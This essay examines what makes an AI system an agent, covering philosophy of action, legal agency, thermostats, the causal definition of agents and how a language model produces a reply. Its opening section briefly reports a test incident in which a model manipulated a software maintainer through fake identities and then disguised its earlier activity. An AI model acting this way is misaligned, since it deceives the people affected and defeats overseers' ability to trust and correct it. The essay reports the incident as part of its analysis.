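# What makes an AI system an agent: persistent state, decision authority, constraint and responsibility

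## What a definition of agency has to settle

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Philosophers study agency as part of the theory of human action. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Computer scientists use the word for a program that works towards a goal with some independence. In the last few years they have mostly meant systems that run on large language models, which now send messages, write and run code, and spend money. These usages developed more or less separately. They conflict when such a system does harm, because people then disagree about whether the system acted or somebody used it.

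*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a case that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models, reported in August 2026. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Described this way, its conduct resembles a con artist's. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July. Fourie observes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in those incidents to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests.

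One response is that people used a tool and the tool went wrong. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes this view of current AI systems in general. It argues that their purposes come from outside and that any randomness in their output is there by the developers' choice. When a system fails to do its job, manufacturers and operators adjust it, as they would any other tool. But Fourie thinks it may make sense to recognise some systems as legal agents, while still holding their developers and owners responsible. These are systems whose behaviour is persistent, autonomous and hard to detect, and isn't accounted for by any particular human decision. The two sides could agree on everything in the test logs and still disagree about whether a system is an agent, because they have different ideas of what an agent is.

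### Actions and events

Events are things that happen, and actions are the events that someone or something *does*. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising an arm once one subtracts the arm's going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a sleeper whose arm goes up when somebody tickles them. The movement is an event but not the sleeper's action. Philosophers usually say that the missing element is an intention of the right kind.

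That answer also counts some things people do unintentionally as actions. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a person flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something the person did, though not on purpose. So even if no human or machine intended a harm, causing it may still be an action rather than a mere event.

The word "agency" also has a much looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that all things that enter into causal relationships can be said to act on each other, so agency in this sense is virtually everywhere. Even a hammer would be an agent, and the word would not help settle a dispute about harm. A definition that counted only deliberate human action would not help either, because it would exclude every AI system regardless of how the system works. The definitions worth examining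 fall between these two.

Definitions of agency come in two kinds. A threshold definition lists conditions, and a system that fails any of them is not an agent. A graded definition treats agency as a matter of degree. For example, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, place systems along seven dimensions. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines the two, with three minimum requirements for being an agent and five dimensions for comparing the systems that qualify. A graded definition avoids a lot of fruitless argument about whether a robotic vacuum cleaner is "really" an agent. But whether a party is liable at all is a yes-or-no question, so anyone who uses a score to answer it has to choose a cut-off.

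### How the word came into computing

Bent traces "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger on the actor model, which organises a program as separate units that send each other messages. They called an actor "an active agent", but it only performed a scripted part on cue, which is much less than most people now mean by the word. Use of the word grew rapidly in the 1990s. One consultancy predicted an agent industry worth about $3.5 billion by 2000.

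In the middle of this, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, separated two meanings. On their weak notion an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
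- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding.

A fairly ordinary piece of background software can have all four. The strong notion adds that designers conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings were not very worried about the lack of a single definition, so long as people were building useful things. But they repeated Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI, and they warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse.

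Bent thinks this has now happened. Two papers at one recent AI conference centred on "agents". In one, the agents were language models in a hierarchy that made medical decisions; in the other, they were systems that learned to play hide and seek by trial and error. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next. A customer-service program in which a model only picks between two fixed branches would seem to be an agent by LangChain's definition but not by Anthropic's. Bent abandons the word "agency" as too laden with philosophy and measures "agenticness" instead.

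Engineers today use "AI agent" to mean a language model and a harness working together towards a goal over several steps. The language model is a trained network that takes in text and computes probabilities for the next piece of text. Software uses those probabilities to pick a piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. By itself, the model can't open a file or send an email, and it retains nothing from one prompt to the next. The harness is the more conventional software around the model. It assembles the model's input from the task, a description of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier work. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as to search the web or make a payment, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

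*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) draws the line in much the same place. A model on its own maps prompts to responses and is not an agent, but a system that runs the model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting can be one. The question "Is this model an agent?" is therefore ambiguous, since the same model may be used in a bare chat window or in a harness with access to a company's credit card. Deployments also differ in who fills three roles: the provider makes the model, the operator deploys it, and the user gives it tasks. One company may fill all three, or they may be split among parties who have never dealt with one another.

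### Four conditions

Writers on agency tend to ask for one or more of the following.

1. Persistent state: the system holds information that outlasts one interaction and changes what the system does later.
2. Decision authority: the system has the standing to settle a course of action, which may mean the ability to choose, permission to choose, or the legal power to bind someone.
3. Constraint: the system acts within limits on what it may do, which others impose on it or which it maintains itself.
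4. Responsibility: the system is responsible for what it does, in a causal, moral or legal sense.

This working list draws on several literatures and is not an official definition. Its items describe different kinds of things, which is clear from who asks for each one.

Engineers' definitions of an agent require state. Foster's has four components: a goal, a generator of courses of action, an interface to an environment, and memory, meaning accumulated state that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour. One of Bent's minimum requirements likewise rules out any system that processes each input independently of earlier ones. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an AI textbook, every agent has a "belief state", which it updates as stimuli come in and uses to decide what to do.

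Lawyers are concerned with authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it must be possible in law to identify which legal person an AI agent acts for in every act, and whether that person has authority for the act, including any authority that one AI agent passes to another. Foster accepts that this matters, since an agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so. But Foster leaves authority out of the definition because it is a relationship between an agent and its principal, not part of the agent's internal computational state. That is a fair objection to including it in a list of what makes a system an agent. An engineer can inspect a system's memory, but finding out what the system had permission to do requires looking at contracts and instructions, which can change while the system stays the same. Memory and permission can also persist separately.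 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes a system that keeps its memories from one that keeps its credentials after the original job is over, and treats the second as a different kind of risk.

The interest in constraint comes from theorists of autonomy, in the sense of self-government. According to Michael Bratman, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fully fledged agent has "self-governing policies" about which of its desires to treat as reasons, so it can oppose some of its own motives. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* applies a related idea to both machines and biological systems, and characterises the strength of a commitment by the constraints under which a system stops making optimal use of its resources. Engineers use "constraint" for the permissions, interfaces and computing power that limit what any AI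 agent can do. Keeping a promise looks like evidence of agency in a way that being confined by a fence does not, so it matters which kind of limit a given system has.

Moral philosophers require an agent to have responsibility, and disagree about whether a machine could have it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. The accommodating camp holds that an AI system could in principle have the capacities for moral agency, such as rationality and normative judgment, if its functional organisation were complex enough. The sceptics reply that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act *for* reasons rather than merely in accordance with them.

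Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish three kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is having brought something about, as a burst pipe is causally responsible for a flood without being to blame for it. Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame. Legal responsibility is being liable, and it can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy. Under strict liability, for example, someone may owe damages despite having taken every care. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, cites strict liability, negligence and recklessness as sources of cases where a person is responsible for an effect although nothing they did or failed to do was intentional. Whether a system meets the fourth condition, responsibility, therefore depends heavily on which kind is meant. Almost everything meets it in the causal sense, but the moral sense may exclude every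 machine yet built, and the legal sense depends on the jurisdiction.

Nobody seems to have proposed all four together as necessary conditions of agency. Kahl's 2026 preprint perhaps comes nearest. Kahl accepts "agentic" as an engineers' label, but argues that the agency relevant to responsibility and governance arises from a need to keep a single seat of evaluative authority intact across incompatible possible futures. This argument connects continuity over time, authority and responsibility, but constraint is not a separate part of it. Foster discusses memory, authority and bounded resources, but includes only memory in the formal definition and leaves accountability to other work.

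### Three tests

A definition of agency may organise a research field well and still be useless for working out who is responsible when something goes wrong. To be useful for that, it has to do well on three tests, which apply to each of the cases that follow.

The first is precision, or whether two informed judges with the same facts would reach the same verdict. Bent requires that an agent be able to "meaningfully and persistently" alter its environment, but the judges could easily disagree about whether sending one email is meaningful. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through planning software, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action as they run, and reserves the word "agency" for the far end. The extremes are clear enough. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a prescribed condition, falls outside Foster's use of the word because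 its developers fixed its responses in advance. The judges will have to use their discretion for systems in the middle. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents Without Agency* raises a deeper difficulty by rejecting the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If agency depends partly on the relations between a system and the people around it, a full technical description of the system won't be enough for the judges to agree.

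The second test is independence, which means that someone can apply the definition without first deciding who is responsible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* fails this test because it counts responsibility among the things that agency implies. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* instead makes a certain kind of agency, the kind that can bear commitments, a requirement for moral responsibility. Each position is coherent alone, but someone who holds both, and has no other way of detecting agency or responsibility, can't establish either one without first establishing the other. Court findings may not solve this problem. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, argues that legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's mental state, and that the law routinely infers or imputes it to allocate blame and manage risk. If that is right, a finding that an AI system "intended" a harm might already contain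 a decision about blame, and citing the finding to support that decision would be circular. The list of four conditions has the same weakness wherever its fourth item means moral or legal responsibility.

The third test is sufficiency, meaning whether a verdict on agency settles who is responsible. Even if everyone agrees that a system is an agent, the questions in *Law at the Speed of AI* about whom it acted for and with what authority remain open. Similarly, children are legal persons, as Fourie notes, and can hold rights and duties, yet they generally can't make contracts or be held accountable as adults are. A verdict that the system is *not* an agent doesn't settle responsibility either, because the provider, the operator and the user can still dispute which of them is responsible.

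*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, includes a proposal from legal scholars to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties to obey the law without being legal persons. Another proposal would give them limited legal personhood, so that they could enter into contracts and assume legal responsibility for their conduct. Under the "legal actors" proposal, a system could break a duty of its own, but the law would still have to name someone else to pay the damages, because a system that isn't a legal person has no money of its own.

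## A thermostat: definitions that look only at behaviour and cause

A thermostat is about the simplest device that anyone has seriously called an agent. A basic one has a temperature sensor, a dial, and a switch that controls a heater. If someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the sensor reads below 20 and off otherwise. Nobody blames it for a cold room or thinks it knows what warmth is, so a definition that counts it as an agent must require very little.

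A thermostat meets each of the four conditions at least in part. Its dial setting outlasts one interaction and changes what the device does later, so it has persistent state. It has its owner's permission to run the heater, its wiring limits what it can do, and it is causally responsible for the room's temperature. But it doesn't maintain any limits of its own, and it has no moral or legal responsibility. Several well-known definitions of agency leave out most of this and depend only on how a system behaves, or on what would make it behave differently.

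### Sensors, actuators and the intentional stance

The usual definition in AI courses comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 1995 version, in which an agent is anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which later editions call actuators. A thermostat qualifies because its thermometer is a sensor and its switch is an actuator. Russell and Norvig also sort agents into kinds, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest kind, which reacts to what it senses by a fixed rule. Goal-based agents are higher in the classification. One example is a robot taxi that uses a model of the city to compare routes before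 it picks one.

The phrase "can be viewed as" is a problem because, with a little ingenuity, one can view almost anything that way. Russell and Norvig answer that they meant the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They point out that one could describe a pocket calculator as perceiving "2 + 2 =" and choosing to display "4", but that this would hardly help anybody understand calculators. Their answer is reasonable in a book about designing programs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a system acted, because almost every system meets the definition.

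In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from what somebody designed it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it would be rational for it to have. He calls the third the intentional stance, and his only test for whether a system is an agent is, roughly, whether this stance predicts its behaviour well. Taking this stance towards a thermostat means attributing to it a belief that the room is too cold and a desire for 20 degrees. This correctly predicts that opening a window in January will bring the heater on, whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a microchip.

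Dennett also answered the objection that this definition lets in everything. He required the stance to supply predictions that weren't available by simpler means. A lectern fails this test, because everyone already knows it will stay put without being told that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. A thermostat barely passes, because "it closes the circuit below 20" predicts its behaviour nearly as well. Dennett saw no point between thermostats and people at which belief stops being a mere manner of speaking and becomes real. His opponents think there is one, and distinguish the intrinsic intentionality that a mind has in its own right from the derived intentionality that people give to their instruments.

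The stance has two weaknesses as a test of agency. The result depends on what else the person making the prediction knows, so an engineer and a tenant could disagree about the same thermostat and both be right. A record of past behaviour may also contain too little evidence to settle the question. In a house that never gets above 20 degrees all winter, a switch jammed in the "on" position behaves exactly like a working thermostat.

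### Floridi and Sanders: agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for three properties:

- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders add that a system has or lacks these properties only at a given level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to track. If the observer tracks the temperature, the dial and the heater, the thermostat is interactive. It isn't autonomous, because it does nothing until the temperature changes, and it isn't adaptive, because its rule stays the same. They judge a hospital thermostat that also monitors how the patients are doing in the same way. They would accept as an agent a futuristic thermostat that was autonomous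 and could regulate its own criteria for operating.

The same device can be classified differently at different levels. To someone who sees only its indicator lamp, an ordinary thermostat changes state with no visible stimulus, so at that level it is autonomous. Floridi and Sanders's main illustration is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each box stands for one of about 300 positions and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. The operator removes the played beads after a loss, doubles them after a draw and quadruples them after a win. Over enough games Menace stops losing. To someone who watches a whole tournament, its way of choosing moves changes with experience, so it is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions sees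 a fixed rule updating the number of beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Similarly, a thermostat that learned its household's habits would be an agent at the tenant's level but not at the programmer's.

Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, since people can compare levels and argue about which one suits a purpose. But it creates a problem for liability, because a company could make its product an agent at the customer's level by keeping the code secret. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responds by contrasting the user's view with the designer's. The designer can see when a system runs on a table of instructions that it can't modify. The paper concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

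### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

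The formal version starts from an ordinary causal model, a set of variables with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Each of these object variables is paired with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the object variable depends on the things that affect it. Four such pairs are enough to model the thermostat.

| Object variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
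| R: the room's temperature now | how often the room is at each temperature |
| D: the switch, on or off | the rule that links the reading to the switch |
| X: the room's temperature in an hour | what the switch, the heater and the weather do to the room |
| U: the occupants' comfort | which temperatures the occupants find comfortable |

R affects both D and X, D affects X, and X affects U.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Forcing the switch off for one hour intervenes on an object variable and leaves every mechanism unchanged. Permanently reversing the heater's wiring intervenes on a mechanism variable, because it changes the relationship between the switch and the room. Anything that can adapt to the change then has the opportunity to do so. After any learning has settled, the experimenter watches many repetitions to see which rule the switch now follows.

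To find the arrows, the experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether that one responds. Most mechanisms in nature don't respond to one another; the way a heater warms a room, for example, doesn't depend on what the occupants like. So if D's mechanism responds to X's, that suggests an agent, because the rule for the switch depends on what the switch does.

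A further test finds out what the rule is *for*, by picking out certain arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from W's mechanism to V's is terminal if it meets two requirements:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter has cut W off from everything that W affects. So W matters for its own sake, and not for what it leads to.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds once the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V affects. So V was adapting because of its consequences.

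V is then a decision node and W is a utility node, the variable that the decision optimises. All other variables are chance nodes. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true structure under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any relationship on any variable. No real building will meet those conditions exactly, but we can still run the test as a thought experiment.

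### The room at 17 degrees

Suppose the room is at 17 degrees and the occupants are most comfortable at 20. With normal wiring, an hour of "on" warms the room to 19, while an hour of "off" lets it cool to 16, so "on" is better. An electrician then reverses the wiring so that "on" cools the room, and an hour of "on" now brings it down to 13. "Off" still leads to 16, so it is now the better choice.

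The ordinary thermostat switches on anyway. At 13 degrees the sensor still reads below 20, so the switch stays on and the room gets colder. The rule "on below 20" is the same under both wirings, so D's mechanism doesn't respond to X's. The model contains no decision node, and Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

If we count the engineer who designs the thermostat as part of the system, and the engineer learns about the wiring before the design is final, the engineer builds a thermostat that switches on *above* 20, so D's mechanism does respond to X's. The engineer wouldn't have done this if the occupants had been equally comfortable at every temperature, so the room's temperature matters only as a means to comfort. But if the occupants came to prefer 15 degrees, the engineer would build for 15, and would ignore that preference only if the switch weren't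 connected to anything. The switch is therefore a decision node and comfort is its utility node, which makes the thermostat, together with the process that created it, an agent.

A third device passes the causal test without the engineer's help. It tries "on" and "off" in various conditions and keeps whichever brings the sensor closer to 20. After the rewiring, it chills the room for a few hours and then changes its rule. If the occupants stopped caring about temperature, this controller would still adapt to changes in the wiring, because its program is designed to reach a reading of 20, regardless of anybody's comfort. The test therefore identifies the room's temperature, X, as the utility node. Unlike the other definitions considered so far, the causal test can distinguish a system that adapts for the occupants' comfort from one that adapts only to keep its sensor near 20, even if the two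 have behaved identically until now.

But the learning has to continue after installation. If the manufacturer trains the controller in a laboratory and freezes its rule before selling it, the controller is no more an agent than the ordinary thermostat. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't.

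### Where the system ends

So the same thermostat is an agent or not, depending on whether the system includes the people who designed it. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Their view has some merit, since a full explanation of why the heater comes on when the room is cold has to mention somebody who wanted a warm room.

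The system could also include a tenant instead of the designer. Many thermostats have a switch for choosing between heating and cooling, and a tenant who heard about the rewiring could flip it. The thermostat and tenant together would then adapt just as well as the thermostat and engineer. The definition doesn't specify which of these systems to examine.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how the choice of variables affects which ones are labelled decisions and utilities. Their example has three variables: the blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out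 correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility that the blueprint serves. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable, but the second should worry accident investigators, because leaving the designer's contribution out of the model can move the label "decision" onto the product.

Timing explains why the thermometer gets that label and the installed thermostat does not. The modeller of the thermometer imagines a change early enough to affect production, whereas the electrician reversed the wires after the thermostat was installed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a series called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, suggest measuring adaptation on several timescales. They borrow a hierarchy from Dennett, in which agents adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker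 fur over many generations. A product line that improves as engineers hear complaints is arguably closer to the species. MacDermott and Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, also co-wrote this series. It ranks humans above fish in agency, and fish above thermostats, so the thermostat now gets a low score instead of the earlier "no".

Others have tried to settle the boundary in advance. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) ignores how a machine came about and looks for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs in a decision problem where part of the world is hidden. This removes the argument about engineers, but the definition is again too generous, since even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world. Miehling and colleagues start from the causal definition and require the system itself to contain what the engineer supplied.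 It must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat because its model of the room is only implicit in its design and its behaviour is fixed.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no such repair will remove the relativity. Its four conditions for agency include having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings and being the source of one's own actions. Whether a thermostat meets them depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments about how to measure each condition, and the same is expected to hold for any rival definition. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that agency would then be a feature of the observer's perspective rather than an objective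 feature of a system. This objection seems too quick when applied to the causal definition, because two people who agree on the variables and on when the change happens can reverse the wires and get the same result. But the experiment can't give them a reason to have chosen those variables.

### Three orders of information processing

Kagan and colleagues want a test of a system's internal workings, because very different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. They rank systems in three classes by how their processing of input changes over time, and suggest that only the highest class could contain agents.

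A Class I system is memoryless. Its output R at time t is its input I multiplied by some gain, plus noise:

R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

The gain α may drift, but never because of the input. Leaving the noise aside, someone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation T, which may filter the input, apply a threshold to it, or combine it with a trace of earlier inputs:

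R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In a Class III system the transformation itself changes, according to some rule G, in the light of the system's own output:

R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t))

Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold. They simulated one example of each class. The thermostat's response showed no lag and no trace of earlier inputs. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage. Its output lagged slightly, and plotting output against input produced a loop, which they take as a sign of memory. The Class III example was a memristor that slowly tunes its own sensitivity, and its loop shifted over time.

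The paper classifies the thermostat inconsistently. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, but a bang-bang controller is an on/off controller. Class II looks right by the paper's own equations. Nobody can work back from "on" to a reading of 17 degrees, since 12 degrees gives the same output, and thresholds are among the operations that the paper assigns to T. Many real thermostats also switch on a little below the setting and off a little above it, to avoid constant clicking. Between those two points, the output depends on what the device was doing before, which produces the kind of loop that Kagan and colleagues treat as memory. The simulation can't show which class is right, because its thermostat switches back and forth on a regular clock regardless of its input.

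An ordinary thermostat still isn't an agent, because Class II isn't enough either. But if the experts who devised a scale can put one of the simplest controllers in two different classes, then it is harder than it sounds to decide whether a system has memory, and so whether it meets the condition of persistent state.

The controller that learns belongs in Class III. On a literal reading of the equations, so does a thermostat whose contacts wear down a little every time it switches on, since its own output changes its rule. Kagan and colleagues claim only that Class III is necessary for agency, not that it is sufficient, so they don't have to call the worn thermostat an agent. The causal definition also requires the rule to change *because* its consequences have changed, which excludes changes due to wear.

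### What the precision is worth

These definitions are much more exact than a requirement that an agent alter its environment "meaningfully". They also easily pass the test of independence, because a person can reverse a heater's wiring and watch what happens without having any opinion about who deserves blame.

But they are not precise about how to build the model. A LessWrong commentary, *discovering agents*, criticises the formalism for giving no way to tell object variables from mechanism variables, and says the paper's own examples are inconsistent on this. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables, such as making sure that one can say how to measure and change each of them, but they agree that their algorithms only work on variables that somebody has already chosen. In the comments under Zac Kenton's post about the paper, Tom Everitt replied to a related doubt that the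 main value of the work is to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". That is a fair defence of the research, but a court couldn't rely on the formalism, because each side in a lawsuit would propose the variables that suited it.

The most common complaint about definitions like these is that they admit too much. Floridi and Sanders accept that they do. They call the enlarged class of agents the main "cost" of their approach, but think an account of what they call "mind-less morality" justifies it. On this view an artificial agent can do good or evil without having free will, mental states or responsibility. Separating agency from responsibility is consistent, but it doesn't close the responsibility gap, where harm occurs and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets the looser notions aside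 because it is about the structure of human agency, not whatever makes a thermostat "agent-like" in a broad and metaphorical sense. It cites the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons and respond to them. The learning controller responds to a change in the wiring, but it can't recognise that a sleeping baby is a reason to keep the room warm.

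*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies a thermostat as a "delegated system" instead of a delegated agent. The thermostat falls below the paper's minimum for agenthood because it keeps a setpoint but only compares it with the current temperature, and because its design fixes in advance whether and when it acts. The label at least implies that a person delegated the task, whereas the sensor-and-actuator definition leaves that person out.

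The causal definition can also fail to identify a person as a separate agent, even when that person is in the model. If a human and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and hope to correct it. It would be a serious error for questions of liability, because a person and a machine normally work towards the same goal.

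Even a correct verdict may be of little use after an accident. Suppose that the rewired heater runs all night, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the flat below. Under the causal definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and its engineer together are. Yet the engineer designed a good thermostat, and the electrician reversed the wires. The electrician isn't part of any agent in the causal model, because reversing the wires was the experimenter's intervention.

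## A language model answering a single prompt

In its simplest use, a language model takes in one prompt, produces one reply and stops. It has no tools or stored notes, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay fixed throughout. Few commercial products are still this simple, but every AI agent contains a language model, so it is useful to know how much agency the model has before anyone adds a harness.

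Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and then wins a concert ticket for the same day. He asks a language model whether he should keep his promise. The reply begins with "Yes" and explains that the friend is counting on him. If a neighbour had written this, we would say the neighbour gave him advice and had a reason for it. Whether we should say the same of the model depends partly on how it produced the words.

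### How the reply comes about

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, go through the process in GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose basic design later models largely share.

1. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257.
2. Each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers, which places it in a space where related tokens lie close together in some respects. "Cat" is near "tiger" in many dimensions, but near "sofa" in one that we might interpret as habitat. A further calculation adds information about word order.
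3. The lists pass through 96 blocks of processing. In each block, "attention" calculations work out how much the tokens matter to one another, and a small neural network transforms the result.
4. Every token in the vocabulary receives a score as a candidate for the next position, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.
5. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text.
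6. The process starts again with the longer text. It stops when the draw produces a special end marker or the text reaches its maximum length.

The formula in step 4 is called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over every token j

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73 per cent and "No" has 27. At a temperature of 0.5, the figures are 88 and 12. The operator can also remove chance by always taking the highest-scoring token. But at a temperature of 1, about a quarter of the people who sent this prompt would get a "No", and the rest of the reply would probably explain why they should go to the concert.

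The only new information that one step passes to the next is the token just drawn. The software also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them in later steps, but this only saves time, since anyone with the weights and the text so far could recalculate them. If the operator stopped the reply after ten words and gave the text to another copy of the model, that copy would compute the same probabilities for the eleventh.

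Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as having no internal state and no memory. They suggest asking it to imagine a number and keep it secret. Unless the number appears in the text, nothing has fixed it, so asking for it several times from the same point in the conversation can produce different numbers. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could record the number there, but that reasoning is also part of the text.

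When the reply ends, the intermediate results disappear and the weights are unchanged. A chat program can send the whole conversation back to the model with the user's next message, which is why chatbots seem to remember earlier messages. If the program doesn't do this, the model answers the next prompt without any of the earlier conversation.

So the bare model lacks persistent state, unlike the thermostat, which keeps its dial setting. The model's weights outlast each reply, but no reply changes them. As for decision authority, the draw determines the next word, but the man still decides what to do on Saturday. The model works within limits that other people set, such as a maximum text length. It is causally responsible for the advice, but that alone doesn't show that it acted.

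### Acting for a reason

Most philosophers approach action through intentional action, and most accounts of it go back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional if one can properly ask "Why?" about it and expect a reason for acting, not just a cause. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing.

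Sometimes the question doesn't apply. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* describes someone who sprays grass killer on a lawn, believing it is weed killer. Asked why, they can only answer "This is grass killer?", which shows that spraying grass killer wasn't intentional, although spraying the lawn was. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jolt people sometimes give as they fall asleep, or when the answer only cites evidence or a cause, such as "I was startled" from someone who knocked over a cup. But "For no particular reason" is a good answer, which Anscombe compares to answering "None" when asked how much money is in your pocket. She also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. For example, the man at the pump doesn't look at his arm to find out that he is pumping.

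Davidson wanted to explain what it means to act because of a reason. He thought that a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, such as a desire, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. But a person can have a reason to do something and do it for a different reason. Someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise helps, but go to the gym only because a friend will be there. For Davidson, losing weight is the person's reason only if that desire and belief cause the exercise. They must also cause it in the right way. In one of his examples, a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves the climber that the rope slips. The desire and belief caused the fall, but the climber didn't drop the man on purpose.

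Anscombe denied that reasons are causes. On Singh's reading, she thought a motive interprets an action by showing why it made sense from the agent's own perspective. When considering a language model, a follower of Davidson therefore has to find internal states that cause its output and amount to a belief and a desire, while a follower of Anscombe has to ask whether the model has a perspective from which the output made sense.

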